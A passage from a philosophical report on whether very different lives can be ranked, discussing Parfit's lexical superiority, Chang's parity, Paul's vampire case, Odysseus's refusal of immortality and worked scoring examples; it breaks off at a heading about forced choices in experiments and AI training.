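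Crisp's *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism* (1997) presents a similar choice, in a passage that BLTC Research reprints on its website about utilitarianism. An angel offers either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, meet with success, travel and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a person floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the chooser likes. Someone who values pleasures only by their intensity and duration has to choose the oyster's life if it is long enough.

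Kraut, who rejects McTaggart's conclusion, considers four ways to resist it:

- **The days do not add up.** The oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts through time, so it has one good now and another later, but never more good overall.
- **The pleasure stops counting.** After some number of days or years, further pleasure is no longer good for the oyster.
- **The pleasure counts for less and less.** Each day adds something, but the total approaches a limit that it never passes.
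- **Human goods belong to a higher order.** Enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

The claim that the value of the days does not add up may be right about oysters, but it does not help with the Drab Eternity, because the person living it can remember yesterday and look forward to tomorrow. The two answers that set a limit on the value of pleasure apply to both cases and keep all goods on one scale.

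Kraut prefers the last answer and thinks it needs no explanation. He thinks the judgment is justified by what people know from experience about mildly pleasant tastes and the best parts of a human life. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers, and says the second is the better student however many C papers the first writes. The comparison is persuasive for C papers, but much less so if the first student writes hundreds of papers that are each very slightly worse than an A. The main objection to the higher-order view depends on cases like that.

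Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that Mill did not need a higher order. On his reading, people can trade the quality of pleasures against their quantity, as they do with wine, which lets Mill answer Crisp's case. But the angel puts no limit on the length of the oyster's life, so if people trade quality for quantity at a fixed rate, the oyster's life eventually becomes better than Haydn's. Haydn's life can remain better only if extra length counts for less and less.

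### Lexical superiority is a ranking

Parfit returned to these questions in 2016 and called the relation lexical superiority. Things of one kind are lexically better than things of another if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. In *Well-Being*, Griffin distinguished two strengths of this relation. Under *trumping*, any amount of the higher good, however small, is better than any amount of the lower. Under *discontinuity*, enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. If Haydn's pleasures trump the oyster's, one minute of them is better than an oyster's eternity. Parfit and Kraut claim only the weaker relation, so they can say that a whole life like Haydn's is better than any oyster's life without deciding whether a single minute of Haydn's pleasures is.

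Philosophers sometimes call both relations incommensurability. Kraut calls his two orders of goods "incommensurable" because there is no common measure of how many of the lower goods would outweigh the higher ones. But if Haydn's life is lexically better than the oyster's, it is better however long the oyster lives, so the two lives are not incommensurable in the sense used in this report.

A lexical rule can even give a complete ranking. Suppose a judge ranks lives by their time in ecstasy and uses drab years only to break ties. This rule is extreme, since one extra second of ecstasy outweighs any number of drab years, but for any two lives, it ranks one higher or ranks them equal.

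Lexical superiority rules out representing the value of each life by a single number. Parfit points out that if further drab days always add the same value, the number for the drab life has no upper limit. But if the Century is better than any drab life, that number must always stay below the Century's. He concludes that numbers are the wrong way to represent such values, not that lexical views are false. The judge's rule avoids this contradiction by keeping two numbers for each life, one for ecstatic years and one for drab years. The drab number can grow forever without adding anything to the ecstatic one.

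### From an adult's life to a baby's pleasures

The main difficulty for Parfit's view, as he admitted in 1986, is defending the claim that the best things are better than *any* amount of what is nearly as good. Cardinal Newman held that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin, but pain and sin belong to quite different categories. Mozart and muzak may seem just as different, but a fairly smooth series connects them, since Haydn is not far below Mozart and other music is not far below Haydn. The claim also conflicts with most people's preferences about their own futures, since few would swap a thousand years with Haydn's music for one year with Mozart's.

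In 2016 Parfit stated the difficulty as an argument about a single life. He imagines human beings who stop developing at younger and younger ages, from adulthood down to birth, each having the best life possible at that stage. He uses the premise that living much longer, with a slightly lower quality of life, is always better for a person. If "better than" is transitive, applying this premise repeatedly implies that a very long life with only the pleasures of a never-developing baby is better than one of the best adult lives. If there were twenty steps and each made the life ten times as long, a baby's life of 8,000 billion billion years would be better than an adult life of eighty years.

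Parfit pointed out that each step seems to make things *better*, so this is not a sorites paradox like the one about the millionaire, in which each step seems to make no difference.

Parfit thinks the best adult lives are lexically better than any baby's life, however long. Gustaf Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that such a view has a surprising consequence, which Fanciullo explains in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*. Suppose that for any life in the series, some long enough life at the next stage down is at least as good. Then some longer life at the next stage is at least as good as eighty adult years, some still longer life at the stage below is at least as good as that one, and so on down to the baby. By transitivity, the baby's life is at least as good as the adult's, which contradicts lexical superiority. So at some stage there must be a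 life that no life at the next stage can match, however long. If any life must be better than, worse than or equal to any other, that life is better than any number of years at a very slightly lower quality.

This sharp drop sounds less absurd if extra years count for less and less. Suppose the value of a life is its quality multiplied by its years, divided by its years plus 20. Then however long the life lasts, its value never reaches the number for its quality.

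| Quality | Years | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80.0 |
| 99 | 800 | 96.6 |
| 98 | 8,000 | 97.8 |
| 97 | 80,000 | 97.0 |
| 1 | Any number | Less than 1 |

The first two steps are improvements. The third is not, however long the life is, because a life of quality 97 cannot be worth 97.8. The difference is tiny, but by then extra years add almost nothing.

Such a view has other problems. On this formula, a life of twenty years already has half the value that an endless life of the same quality could have. Parfit objects that such views cannot apply to suffering, because the badness of more suffering never declines. He was writing about the number of people who suffer, but the point also applies to one person, since the thousandth year of misery does not seem less bad than the first. He also thinks it implausible to apply diminishing value only to good lives.

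Another way to soften the drop is to treat its location as vague, so that it occurs somewhere in the series but there is no fact about where. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, replies that if it is implausible that a long life of slightly lower quality is worse, it hardly helps to make it indeterminate whether it is worse. Her reply is weaker than it looks, because people accept that every way of making "bald" precise puts the boundary at some single hair. But no single hair makes an enormous difference, whereas at the drop no number of extra years makes up for a slight loss of quality.

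### Neighbouring lives that are only imprecisely equal

Parfit's own answer is to reject the premise that the longer, slightly worse life is better. He also denies that it is worse. The two lives are at most imprecisely equal, the relation that he thinks holds between the writer's life and the doctor's. Since "not better than" is not a transitive relation between such lives, he can accept both of these claims:

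- The best adult lives are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at twelve. Those are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at eleven, and so on down to the age of one.
- The best adult lives *are* lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing as babies or young children.

A simple rule shows that this combination is consistent. The rule numbers the stages from 20 for an adult down to 0 for a newborn. If one life is at least five stages higher than another, it is better, whatever their lengths. Otherwise, one life is better only if it is at least as high and at least as long as the other, and either higher or longer. This rule is transitive. It ranks eighty adult years above a life of any length at stage 15 or below, and leaves them unranked against longer lives at stages 16 to 19. So no life is lexically better than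 lives at the next stage down. The rule has a sharp boundary between stages 16 and 15, which Parfit would avoid by adding a zone where it is indeterminate which relation holds.

He defends this answer by saying that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He finds it less implausible that neighbouring lives are imprecisely equal than that a baby's pleasures could be better than the best adult life. He also distrusts arguments that consider small steps one at a time. For example, many acts of pollution have effects too slight to seem wrong, but together they overheat the atmosphere.

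The drawback is that the gap between neighbours has to persist. Suppose that eighty years at one stage are imprecisely equal to eight hundred at the next, but that eight million years at the next stage would be better than the eighty. Then the chain can continue from the eight million years. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz concluded that a gap stops the chain only if no increase in length closes it. Parfit accepts this, and says that a slight loss of quality never outweighs a gain in quantity and is never outweighed by one. So a person who lost a barely noticeable amount of quality and gained a billion years would not be better off. That is hard to believe, though easier to believe than the claim that she would be worse off.

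### Chang's answer by parity

Chang doubts that imprecise equality can avoid the sharp drop. If it is a kind of equality, as its name suggests, a large enough improvement to one of two imprecisely equal lives should make that life better than the other. The chain could then continue with improved lives, and the sharp drop would return further along. Parfit can reply that imprecise equality, as he defines it, need not behave like equality. But he still has to explain why adding years is never a large enough improvement.

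She also objects that some chains lead to a false conclusion even though nothing in them is lexically better than anything else. Her example concerns populations, but a similar one for a single life starts with a hundred superb years. Each step lowers the quality slightly and adds one year, so after fifty steps the person has a hundred and fifty mediocre years. That life seems worse than the first, though a million mediocre years might well be better. Parity may not be needed to explain this case. The simplest way to measure a life's total value is to multiply quality by length. If the first step lowers quality from 100 to 99 and raises length from 100 years to 101, the total falls from 10,000 to 9,999, so even that step makes the life slightly worse. Chang suggests adjusting the numbers until each step seems better, but if each step really were better on this measure, the final life would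 be better on it too.

Chang's own answer starts from a principle she calls Compensation: a large gain in quantity can make up for a small loss in quality. Similarly, a baker who has no vanilla may use orange essence, and the cake need not taste worse than the original. People usually assume that if a gain makes up for a loss, the result must be equally good or better. If it is equally good, a little more of the gain makes it better, and the chain continues. Chang thinks the gain can also raise the longer life from worse to *on a par* with the shorter one, which stops the chain without abandoning Compensation.

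She gives a separate argument that the neighbours are comparable. The neighbours here are 100 years at quality 50 and 1,000 years at quality 49. A third life, of 1,000 years at quality 50, is plainly better than the 100-year life, so those two are comparable. The life at quality 49 differs from this third life only by a slight loss in one respect. By the difference principle that Chang used for Mozart and Michelangelo, that loss cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the original neighbours are comparable too. The argument depends on this principle, so it is open to the same objections from Elson, Andersson and Boot.

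Parity also has to persist however long the lower life becomes, and Chang uses an example about pain to explain how it could. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture would prevent a person from living anything like a normal human life, and so would seventy years of slightly less excruciating torture. Chang holds that the two are on a par in painfulness, and that adding more years would not change this because the fact that the pain destroys a person's life "swamps" the extra quantity.

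The example is unconvincing as it stands. A person in her sixty-sixth year of torture still has strong reason to want it to end, even if she has lost all hope of a normal life. Chang seems to have shifted from asking how painful the torture is to asking how much it ruins a life, and the extra years matter less to the second question. If Chang's idea applied to mild pleasures, a billion years of them might be on a par with two billion, other things being equal. Few people tempted by the adding-up argument would accept that.

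### Giving up transitivity

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin accept every step in such chains but reject the conclusion. On their view, "better than" is not transitive, so each life in the series can be better than the one before and the first can still be better than the last. They use chains of pains that run from torture to minor discomforts lasting many years.

If Rachels and Temkin are right, no life in the series is best. Someone who always swapped her life for a better one would go from the adult's life down through the twenty steps to the baby's, and then back to the adult's. Chang thinks they have at most shown that some overall notion of betterness is not transitive. The puzzle would still need an answer, because it also arises for the ordinary "better than", which she takes to be transitive.

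Rejecting transitivity does not remove every abrupt change either. Theron Pummer observes that if the second life in the series is better than the first and the last is not, then some life that is better than the first is followed immediately by one that is not. These two neighboring lives compare differently with the first even though they differ only slightly in quality.

### One ecstatic minute in every hundred years

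Fanciullo allows that imprecision can block the original chain but argues that a nearly identical conclusion gets through. Imprecision arises only where two things differ in quality, and not where they differ only in length, as Parfit's two equally intense pains do. He builds his case with populations, dividing superb lives into minute-long ones and then adding drab years to each. Within one life, a parallel argument goes like this:

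1. Cut the Century of Ecstasy into minutes and spread them out, with one minute in every hundred years. Each minute is as good as it was, so the person has lost nothing.
2. Fill the gaps with muzak and potatoes. This adds something worth having and takes nothing away.
3. The resulting life is therefore better than the Century of Ecstasy.

A century contains about 52.6 million minutes, so this life lasts a little over five billion years, almost all of it drab. Parfit could not easily call it imprecisely equal to the Century because, as Fanciullo points out, imprecise equality is plausible only when something is lost in exchange for a gain. An investment banker who takes up mildly rewarding writing on the side gains a different kind of good, but her life is simply better than before.

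The first step is the doubtful one. Kraut notes that people hear each moment of a piece of music in light of what came before and what they expect to follow, so an isolated minute may not be as good as the same minute in a concert. Fanciullo supplies each minute with the memories that would have gone with it, which may make the isolated minute of music as good. Supplying memories cannot do the same for friendship or achievement, which people build up over years. The argument is therefore strongest against Parfit if the Century's value consists of feelings that a person can have one minute at a time.

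### Which lives remain unranked

The judgment that the Century is better than the Drab Eternity is more secure than most judgments about lives so unlike our own. Parfit remarks that nobody can imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours, so such a life is a poor test of a theory. But people can imagine the muzak and potatoes of the Drab Eternity, though not its length, and they can understand the claim that no length would make it better than the Century.

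The two versions of the case also have different weaknesses. Someone who imagines herself in the Drab Eternity may be reacting to boredom, which the case rules out. In 2016 Parfit observed that people with only muzak and potatoes might compose long poems or find such a life worse than nothing. He suggested imagining much simpler creatures instead, with slight pleasures like those of cows munching grass. The oyster version avoids the problem of boredom, but a person may wonder whether an oyster's life could be hers. Most people give the same answer in both versions, so neither weakness fully explains that answer.

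A bias may still affect both judgments. Fanciullo cites psychological research finding that people undervalue length when they judge lives, because they attend more to average happiness than to the total. This is a reason to think that people underrate very long, mildly pleasant lives. It does not show that a long enough oyster's life is better than Haydn's, since people may also have other reasons to prefer Haydn's.

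If the Century is better, and no life in the series is better than the next one down, some life in between must be incommensurable with the Century. Somewhere down the series is the first life that is worse than the Century. The life just before it is not worse than the Century. If that earlier life were better than the Century or equally good, it would also be better than the life after it, which we have ruled out. So that life and the Century are incommensurable.

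How much lower in quality that life is depends on how one responds to the chain argument. On Parfit's account, incommensurability may hold only between lives of nearly the same quality. On Chang's, the first steps can be real improvements, so the unranked life may be much duller than the Century, perhaps ten thousand pleasant but unremarkable years. Many people would hesitate between that and a hundred years of ecstasy, though they would readily choose Haydn's life over an oyster's, however long the angel made the oyster's life.

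## Immortals and vampires against ordinary human lives

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso keeps Odysseus on her island for seven years and offers to make him ageless and immortal if he stays. He chooses to sail home to his wife Penelope, knowing that he will grow old and die. The life he turns down is attractive, unlike the dull long lives that were judged worse than Haydn's and the Century of Ecstasy. In Emily Wilson's translation, which the Magis Center quotes, he admits that Penelope could never match Calypso's beauty and adds, "But even so, I want to go back home."

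Calypso offers Odysseus an exotic life, one far outside human experience. People often suspect that nobody can rank such lives against ordinary ones. They may mean that nobody knows enough to rank them, that even someone who knew everything would find neither life better, or that no single standard applies to both.

### What Odysseus would lose

Martha Nussbaum discusses Odysseus's refusal of immortality in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her 1990 collection *Love's Knowledge*. On her reading, he chooses a whole form of life, along with the kinds of love, excellence and achievement that exist only within it. Human limits help make these goods what they are. A footrace, for example, would be pointless between runners who could cross any distance at will. Nussbaum distinguishes striving to be a better human being from wanting to stop being human, and she doesn't ask people to accept every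 limit.

Nussbaum argues that human values depend on mortality in *The Therapy of Desire*, in a chapter on the Roman poet Lucretius, who compared life to a banquet with a natural end. Fischer (1999) sets out her argument and replies to it in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*. Nussbaum thinks courage involves a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation matters to beings who can fall ill and eventually die from excess. Justice and generosity concern the sharing of things that people need to stay alive. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. People also pursue many activities intensely because they know their opportunities will run out. She concludes that without mortality we would see "the death of value as we know it".

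Fischer doubts that values would change so much. An immortal can still face horrible pain, disfigurement or separation from the people he loves, and needs courage to face them. Children who cannot die can still come to harm, so they need parents to protect them. An immortal couple has reason to work at their marriage, because the misery of a failed one could last indefinitely. Fischer also gives a light-hearted example about philosophers, who take pride in getting a paper into a leading journal. Endless time to write and submit papers might seem to make this meaningless. But it also allows for endless rejections, and immortal philosophers might aim to publish regularly instead of once. (Someone who had lived that long and published one paper would have some explaining to do.)

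Most of Fischer's examples work only for immortals who can still suffer. Going by Calypso's offer, Odysseus would be one of them, since she promises him freedom from age and death but doesn't mention pain. He would probably keep more human goods than Nussbaum's argument suggests, though not all of them. He could never risk his life for a friend, and he would never have to decide what to do with his last years.

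### Worse, incommensurable or noncomparable

Even if Nussbaum is right about at least some of these goods, it doesn't follow that the mortal and immortal lives are noncomparable. Human standards for particular goods may not apply to an immortal. Nobody can rank the immortal Odysseus on courage in the face of death, just as nobody can rank Michelangelo on musical performance. But Marta and Idris could not be compared as parents either, and it still made sense to ask whose life was better for the person living it. The immortal Odysseus would enjoy some days and regret others, so his life could go well or badly for him.

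The exception would be a change that ended Odysseus's existence. A chapter in *Political Theory on Death and Dying* argues that he stays mortal because he wants to remember. Calypso tries to charm him into forgetting Ithaca, and according to the chapter, this puts his soundness of mind and his identity at stake. If forgetting would end Odysseus, the immortal on the island would be somebody else, whose pleasures would not be good for Odysseus. But he could still compare going home with ceasing to exist, and going home would plainly be better.

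Nussbaum's conclusion concerns value "as we know it", which leaves room for goods that only immortals have. To show that the immortal life is worse for the person living it, she would also need to show that such goods, together with the human goods that remain, could not make up for what he loses. Her argument gives this some support, because the goods she lists are central to most people's lives. But if Fischer is right that much of what we value survives, the immortal life has more years and perhaps more pleasure, while the mortal life has goods that depend on risk and need. If reasonable people can weigh these differently, the lives may well be incommensurable.

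Odysseus's preference for a mortal life doesn't show that the mortal life is better than the immortal one Calypso offers. He tells her that if a god strikes him at sea, he will endure that too, so he would still choose the voyage if it went worse than he hopes. His preference is firm, but it could still be optional. On Rabinowicz's account, the mortal life is better only if everyone in Odysseus's position *must* prefer it. If another sailor with the same information could accept Calypso's offer without making a mistake, the lives are on a par.

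The offer also combines immortality with exile. Odysseus says he wants to go home, which would be an equally good reason to refuse forty mortal years on the island. A cleaner test would offer him immortality in Ithaca, though he would have to watch Penelope grow old and die. Homer doesn't say whether he would accept, so his refusal is weaker evidence about immortality than about the importance of home.

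### A life that nobody can know in advance

The second case is about knowledge. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*. A person has one chance to become a vampire, through a swift and painless bite. She will gain new senses, speed and immortal strength, but she will have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. All her friends have done it and love it. They tell her that their lives have a new sense of purpose, and that a mere human cannot understand what being a vampire is like.

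Paul argues that she cannot choose rationally in the way people naturally want to:

1. She wants to choose by asking what her life would be like for her, as a human and as a vampire.
2. To do this, she has to assign a value to what each life would be like.
3. She cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until she is one.
4. So she cannot assign a value to the vampire's life on this basis, and cannot compare it with her own.

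Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it. Her low-stakes example is durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. Someone who has never eaten it cannot decide between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste they prefer. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what someone cares about. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child or, for a deaf person, learning to hear with a cochlear implant.

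Paul allows that testimony gives some information, but the chooser's friends are now vampires, with vampires' preferences. John Stuart Mill proposed that we find out which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who know both. The friends know both lives, but the bite may have altered their standards. In Bloom's *Arguing with the Vampire*, the narrator can list what he would give up, including sunlight, contact with people he loves and perhaps his tenured job. He is more troubled that he cannot imagine the life he would get in return. Paul answers in *Reply to Symposiasts* that his gut feelings conflict with the testimony, and that he will be happy with his choice whichever he follows. If so, being glad afterwards is poor evidence that a person chose the better life.

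Paul argues only that the chooser cannot find out beforehand how the vampire's life compares with the human's. Either life may still be far better than the other, so her argument does not show that they are incommensurable. Her conclusion also depends on a particular picture of choice. According to *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Paul sees this picture as the cultural paradigm for rational decisions.

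Paul suggests that the person should instead ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) explains that this discovery has value whether the experiences are good or bad. That value can therefore give someone a reason to accept the bite, but she cannot use it to find out which life would be better for her, since she would make the discovery whether she became a happy vampire or a miserable one.

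### Chang's reply to Paul

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) argues that very few experiences are as unknowable in advance as Paul thinks. A person who has never had a child has cared for others, been tired and been afraid. She knows the range of ways people respond to parenthood, and she can ask parents who resemble her. Chang thinks that an experience is wholly unknown in advance only if it consists in using a basic capacity, such as one of the senses, that no human has used before. She grants that becoming a vampire is plausibly such a case, so her first reply to Paul covers most real choices but not his fictional one.

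Chang's second reply is that people can value an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul accepts that being eaten by a shark would be horrible, and sets such cases aside. Chang also asks why probabilities would not be enough. Mike May regained partial sight after forty-three years of blindness. Before the operation, he might have estimated a 50 percent chance that seeing would be thrilling, 35 percent that it would be confusing and depressing, and 10 percent that it would be frightening, with the remainder spread over other reactions. He had been thrilled, depressed and frightened before, so he could roughly value each outcome and work out an average. But Chang exempts experiences wholly unlike any that humans have had, so this method does not cover becoming a vampire either.

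Chang's last reply is that a life contains more than feelings. May could know that sight would bring him more independence and greater intimacy with his family. Chang thinks objective goods like these matter much more to most such choices than what the experience is like. In a footnote she extends the point to lives as a vampire, a bat or a squirrel. A squirrel's life is probably worse than a human's, at least from a human's present standpoint, but she finds the vampire's case less clear.

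Paul's chooser knows she would be strong, long-lived and unable to walk in the sun, and these facts seem to count for something. But the value she can assign on this basis may be very rough. Chang's examples of successful rough comparisons are between seeing and getting a hot poker in the eye, and between having a child and being skinned alive. Nearly any life is better than such torture, so being able to make these comparisons doesn't mean she can rank a vampire's life against a good human one.

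Chang adds that a person might rationally treat two roughly valued options as on a par. This conflates uncertainty about how options compare with parity between them. Suppose someone must choose between £100 and a sealed box that contains either £1 or £1,000. She can value the box only roughly, but it is not on a par with £100, because its contents are worth either more or less. On Chang's theory, a person who faces options on a par can create a new reason by committing herself to one, but committing to the box doesn't put more money in it. Likewise, if the vampire's life is worse and the chooser doesn't know it, committing herself to it may do nothing to make it the better choice.

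### Whose ranking counts

The bite also changes what the person wants. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that standard theories of rational choice break down when a choice replaces a person's preferences, because she then has no stable set of preferences by which to judge the options. Chang describes several ways a theory could handle such choices. The person could rely on her present preferences, after accounting for how they will change. She could rely on the preferences of an ideal self who knows every relevant fact about her present and future. Or she could put the choice off and approach it in small steps, which is impossible in Paul's example because the vampires make only one offer.

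Chang also notes that two conflicting rankings can both be rational if the options are on a par, or if each ranking corresponds to a different way of making an indeterminate comparison precise. Suppose, for example, that the vampire's life has the writer's scores from the two-good example and the human life has the doctor's. If the bite raises the woman's weight on enjoyment from 0.4 to 0.6, she prefers the human life before it and the vampire's afterwards. She makes no mistake either time, and neither life is better.

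If the bite instead moved her weight to 0.95, well outside the permissible range, her enthusiasm would be evidence of what the bite does to people, not that a vampire's life is better. So before she can count her friends' testimony, she needs a view on whether a vampire's way of weighing goods is reasonable, which their reports of how pleased they are cannot settle.

### Posthuman lives

A similar dispute concerns people whom technology might one day change. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2023) explains that transhumanists argue for using medical technology to transform human nature into something better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a person *posthuman* if she has some capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), he argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely worthwhile, and that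 it could be good for human beings to become posthuman. He asks readers to imagine gaining health, understanding and emotional depth gradually, so that they welcome each stage before the next arrives. Elsewhere he compares people with chimpanzees, which cannot grasp what it is like to be human. On this view, our inability to appreciate posthuman goods is not evidence that they are worthless.

Nicholas Agar takes the other side in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts modest enhancements but rejects radical ones, partly because he thinks members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that lack value for members of another. On this view, a human may rightly not want a life that a posthuman rightly treasures. In his later book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he worries that a radical change could also alter how a person evaluates much of her earlier life. Her approval afterwards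 would then be weak support for the change, as in the vampire case.

On Agar's view, a human can rank her own life above the posthuman one, and a posthuman can do the reverse. He and Bostrom disagree about whether the two are answering the same question. If "good for her" always means "good for her as the kind of being she now is", the human's ranking should guide the human's choice. If it means "good for the person, whatever kind of being she becomes", both rankings are evidence about one comparison. Chang allows that someone kept alive for five hundred years by technology could still be the same person, provided that being human is not essential to being a person or to being her. That favours the second meaning, since a person who would survive the change has an interest in how her later centuries go.

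Bostrom's gradual path has a different weakness. If every stage is better for the person than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the first, however strange that last stage is. But a person might gain understanding at every stage while slowly losing goods that depend on human needs, so some stages might not be better overall. Bostrom's case is strongest if posthumans lose little or nothing, because a life with more of every good is better however the goods are weighted.

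Others oppose radical change on moral grounds. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* rejects appeals to repugnance, since people can easily use them to defend irrational bias. It finds a better basis for limits on such change in Nussbaum's capabilities approach, a theory of justice about what people are able to do and be. Such limits could be justified even if a life beyond them were better for the person living it, just as theft is wrong even though a stolen fortune may improve the thief's life.

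### Extreme scores and ordinary ones

The two-good example also shows how much a life's strangeness affects whether someone can rank it. The permissible weights on enjoyment again run from 0.4 to 0.6, and one life is better than another only if its total is higher at every permissible weight.

| First life | Second life | Totals at *w* = 0.4 | Totals at *w* = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | (4, 10) | 6.4 and 7.6 | 7.6 and 6.4 | Incommensurable |
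| (100, 4) | (4, 100) | 42.4 and 61.6 | 61.6 and 42.4 | Incommensurable |
| (100, 4) | (4, 10) | 42.4 and 7.6 | 61.6 and 6.4 | First life better |

The middle row compares two exotic lives, one with ten times the writer's enjoyment and the other with ten times the doctor's achievement. The first needs more than 48 extra units of enjoyment to become better, whereas the writer's life needed more than 3. When enjoyment has a weight of 0.4, one unit of achievement is worth 1.5 units of enjoyment. The first exotic life is 96 units behind in achievement, which is worth 144 units of enjoyment, but only 96 units ahead in enjoyment, so it falls short by 48. An extra 10 units of enjoyment would have made the writer's life clearly better than the doctor's but would leave the exotic pair unranked. Whether an improvement counts as small therefore depends on how far apart the lives are.

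The last row compares the first exotic life with the doctor's ordinary one. The exotic life is easily better, with 96 more units of enjoyment and only 6 fewer of achievement. It would fail to be better only if a reasonable judge could count a unit of achievement as worth at least sixteen units of enjoyment, a weight on enjoyment of about 0.06 or lower. A perfectionist who thinks enough achievement is better than any amount of pleasure might accept such a weight, but few people live by one.

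A life can therefore be extreme and still be easy to rank against an ordinary one. The comparison fails when the other life is just as extreme in a different good, or when nothing determines the weights of the goods. The second problem may arise for the vampire's life. Suppose vampires have a good that humans lack entirely, perhaps the understanding of reality that Paul's vampires boast about. A vampire's life scores 4 for enjoyment, 4 for achievement and 100 for the new good, while a human life scores 10, 10 and 0. If the new good has weight *v* and the other two share the rest equally, the vampire's total is 4 + 96*v* and the human's is 10 − 10*v*. The vampire's life is then better if *v* is above about 0.057.

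If every permissible weight for the new good is at least 0.1, the vampire's life is better. If a reasonable judge may give it any weight from 0 to 0.1, the lives are incommensurable, despite the vampire's score of 100. People have long practice in trading enjoyment and achievement for each other, which may narrow the range of reasonable weights for those goods. But nobody has had to give up friends or pleasure for a vampire's understanding of reality. Human practice therefore does little to determine the weight of that understanding, although there may be a correct weight that nobody has discovered.

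### What full knowledge would add

Someone who cannot rank the vampire's life against her own might try the small-improvement test. She imagines that the vampire gets one more good evening a year, and she still cannot say which life is better. She would react the same way if she merely did not know how the lives compare, so the test does not show that they are incommensurable.

Suppose that the human life scores (4, 10) and the vampire's scores either (1, 4) or (100, 4), and she doesn't know which. In the first case the human life is better at every permissible weight, and in the second the vampire's life is. One life is definitely better, so the lives are not incommensurable. Now add one unit of enjoyment to the vampire's life, which becomes (2, 4) or (101, 4). She is exactly as uncertain as before. Even with six extra units, the worse of the two possibilities is still worse than the human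 life. Her hesitation survives the improvement because she doesn't know the scores, not because of anything about how the lives compare. (Strictly, she isn't entitled to the argument's first premise, since one of the lives is in fact better.)

She can separate the two without finding out what the vampire's life is really like. She takes each way it might turn out, supposes that it is so, and asks which life would then be better. If one life or the other is better in each case, as in this example, ignorance of the lives is enough to explain her hesitation. If neither is better in some case, she repeats the small-improvement test on that case alone. With (100, 4) against (4, 100), she knows everything about what both lives contain and still cannot rank them, even after a small improvement to one, so ignorance of their contents cannot explain her hesitation.

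Paul could object that this only moves the problem. The chooser can easily suppose that the vampire's life scores 100 for enjoyment, but she cannot vividly imagine what that enjoyment would be like. This objection is fair, and the test works best when she can describe the possibilities in terms she understands, such as being lonely, bored or delighted. The test suits Calypso's offer better than the vampire's, since Odysseus already knows the island and the company.

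The test also leaves another kind of ignorance in place. Chang points out that May might know exactly what seeing would be like and still be unsure how much value to give it. Similarly, a chooser might know everything about two lives except the correct weight for enjoyment. An epistemicist can say that the correct weight is 0.47, that one life is therefore better, and that no human being will ever find this out. Supposing that the chooser knows the correct weight too would assume that there is a single correct weight, which defenders of incommensurability deny. The remaining hesitation could also reflect indeterminacy, for the reasons that Gustafsson and Wasserman gave against the original argument.

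Chang answers in *Hard Choices* that people need only *practical certainty*, not knowledge, to reach a verdict. Practical certainty is enough confidence for what is at stake. Someone on her way to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need much more confidence to be practically certain that she had not left her baby in a locked car. Chang thinks a person can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. She may be right about a choice between a pie and a sorbet, but on her account the required confidence rises with the stakes, and someone choosing between a human life and a vampire's has an enormous amount at stake and very little evidence. Paul's chooser is therefore unlikely to be practically certain of anything about how the lives compare, including that they are incommensurable.

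First-person authority doesn't help either. *Hard Choices* describes a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, and who has authority over which would hurt her more. Her authority is plausible because she has had pains and headaches, but nobody has that kind of authority over senses they have never used.

### Cases that people cannot imagine

Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining a Utility Monster, a being who gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Utilitarianism seems to require people to sacrifice everything to the monster. Parfit replied that a life millions of times more worth living than ours is a poor test of a theory.

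The same caution applies to the claim that human and exotic lives are incommensurable. Someone who feels that a vampire's life cannot be ranked against a human one may have no definite idea of what the vampire's life is like. In that case the feeling is weak evidence for incommensurability, just as a shudder at the Utility Monster is weak evidence against utilitarianism. Bostrom faces the same difficulty, because readers who approve of the early stages of his gradual path can picture them much better than the last.

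This problem is worse in some cases than in others. The Drab Eternity extends a familiar kind of life, and so does Odysseus's immortality, at least for the first few centuries. A person can picture another year with Calypso and ask what it would add. The vampire's life is unfamiliar in kind as well as in length, so a person can't picture it by imagining more familiar days.

Parfit's remark raises a doubt about the weights, though not about the arithmetic, since nobody has to imagine the lives that score 100 to work out what follows from their scores. People develop a sense of what is reasonable by trading ordinary amounts of enjoyment and achievement, and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 might not hold for amounts nobody has ever had. This doubt affects some verdicts much more than others. The life at (100, 4) stays better than the doctor's unless the range stretches down to about 0.06, so even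 someone very unsure of the weights can be fairly confident about that comparison. The two exotic lives tie at a weight of exactly 0.5, so a small shift in the permissible range, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.51–0.71, would make the life of enjoyment better. Someone who cannot imagine either life cannot easily rule out such a shift.

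## What forced choices record, in experiments and in AI training

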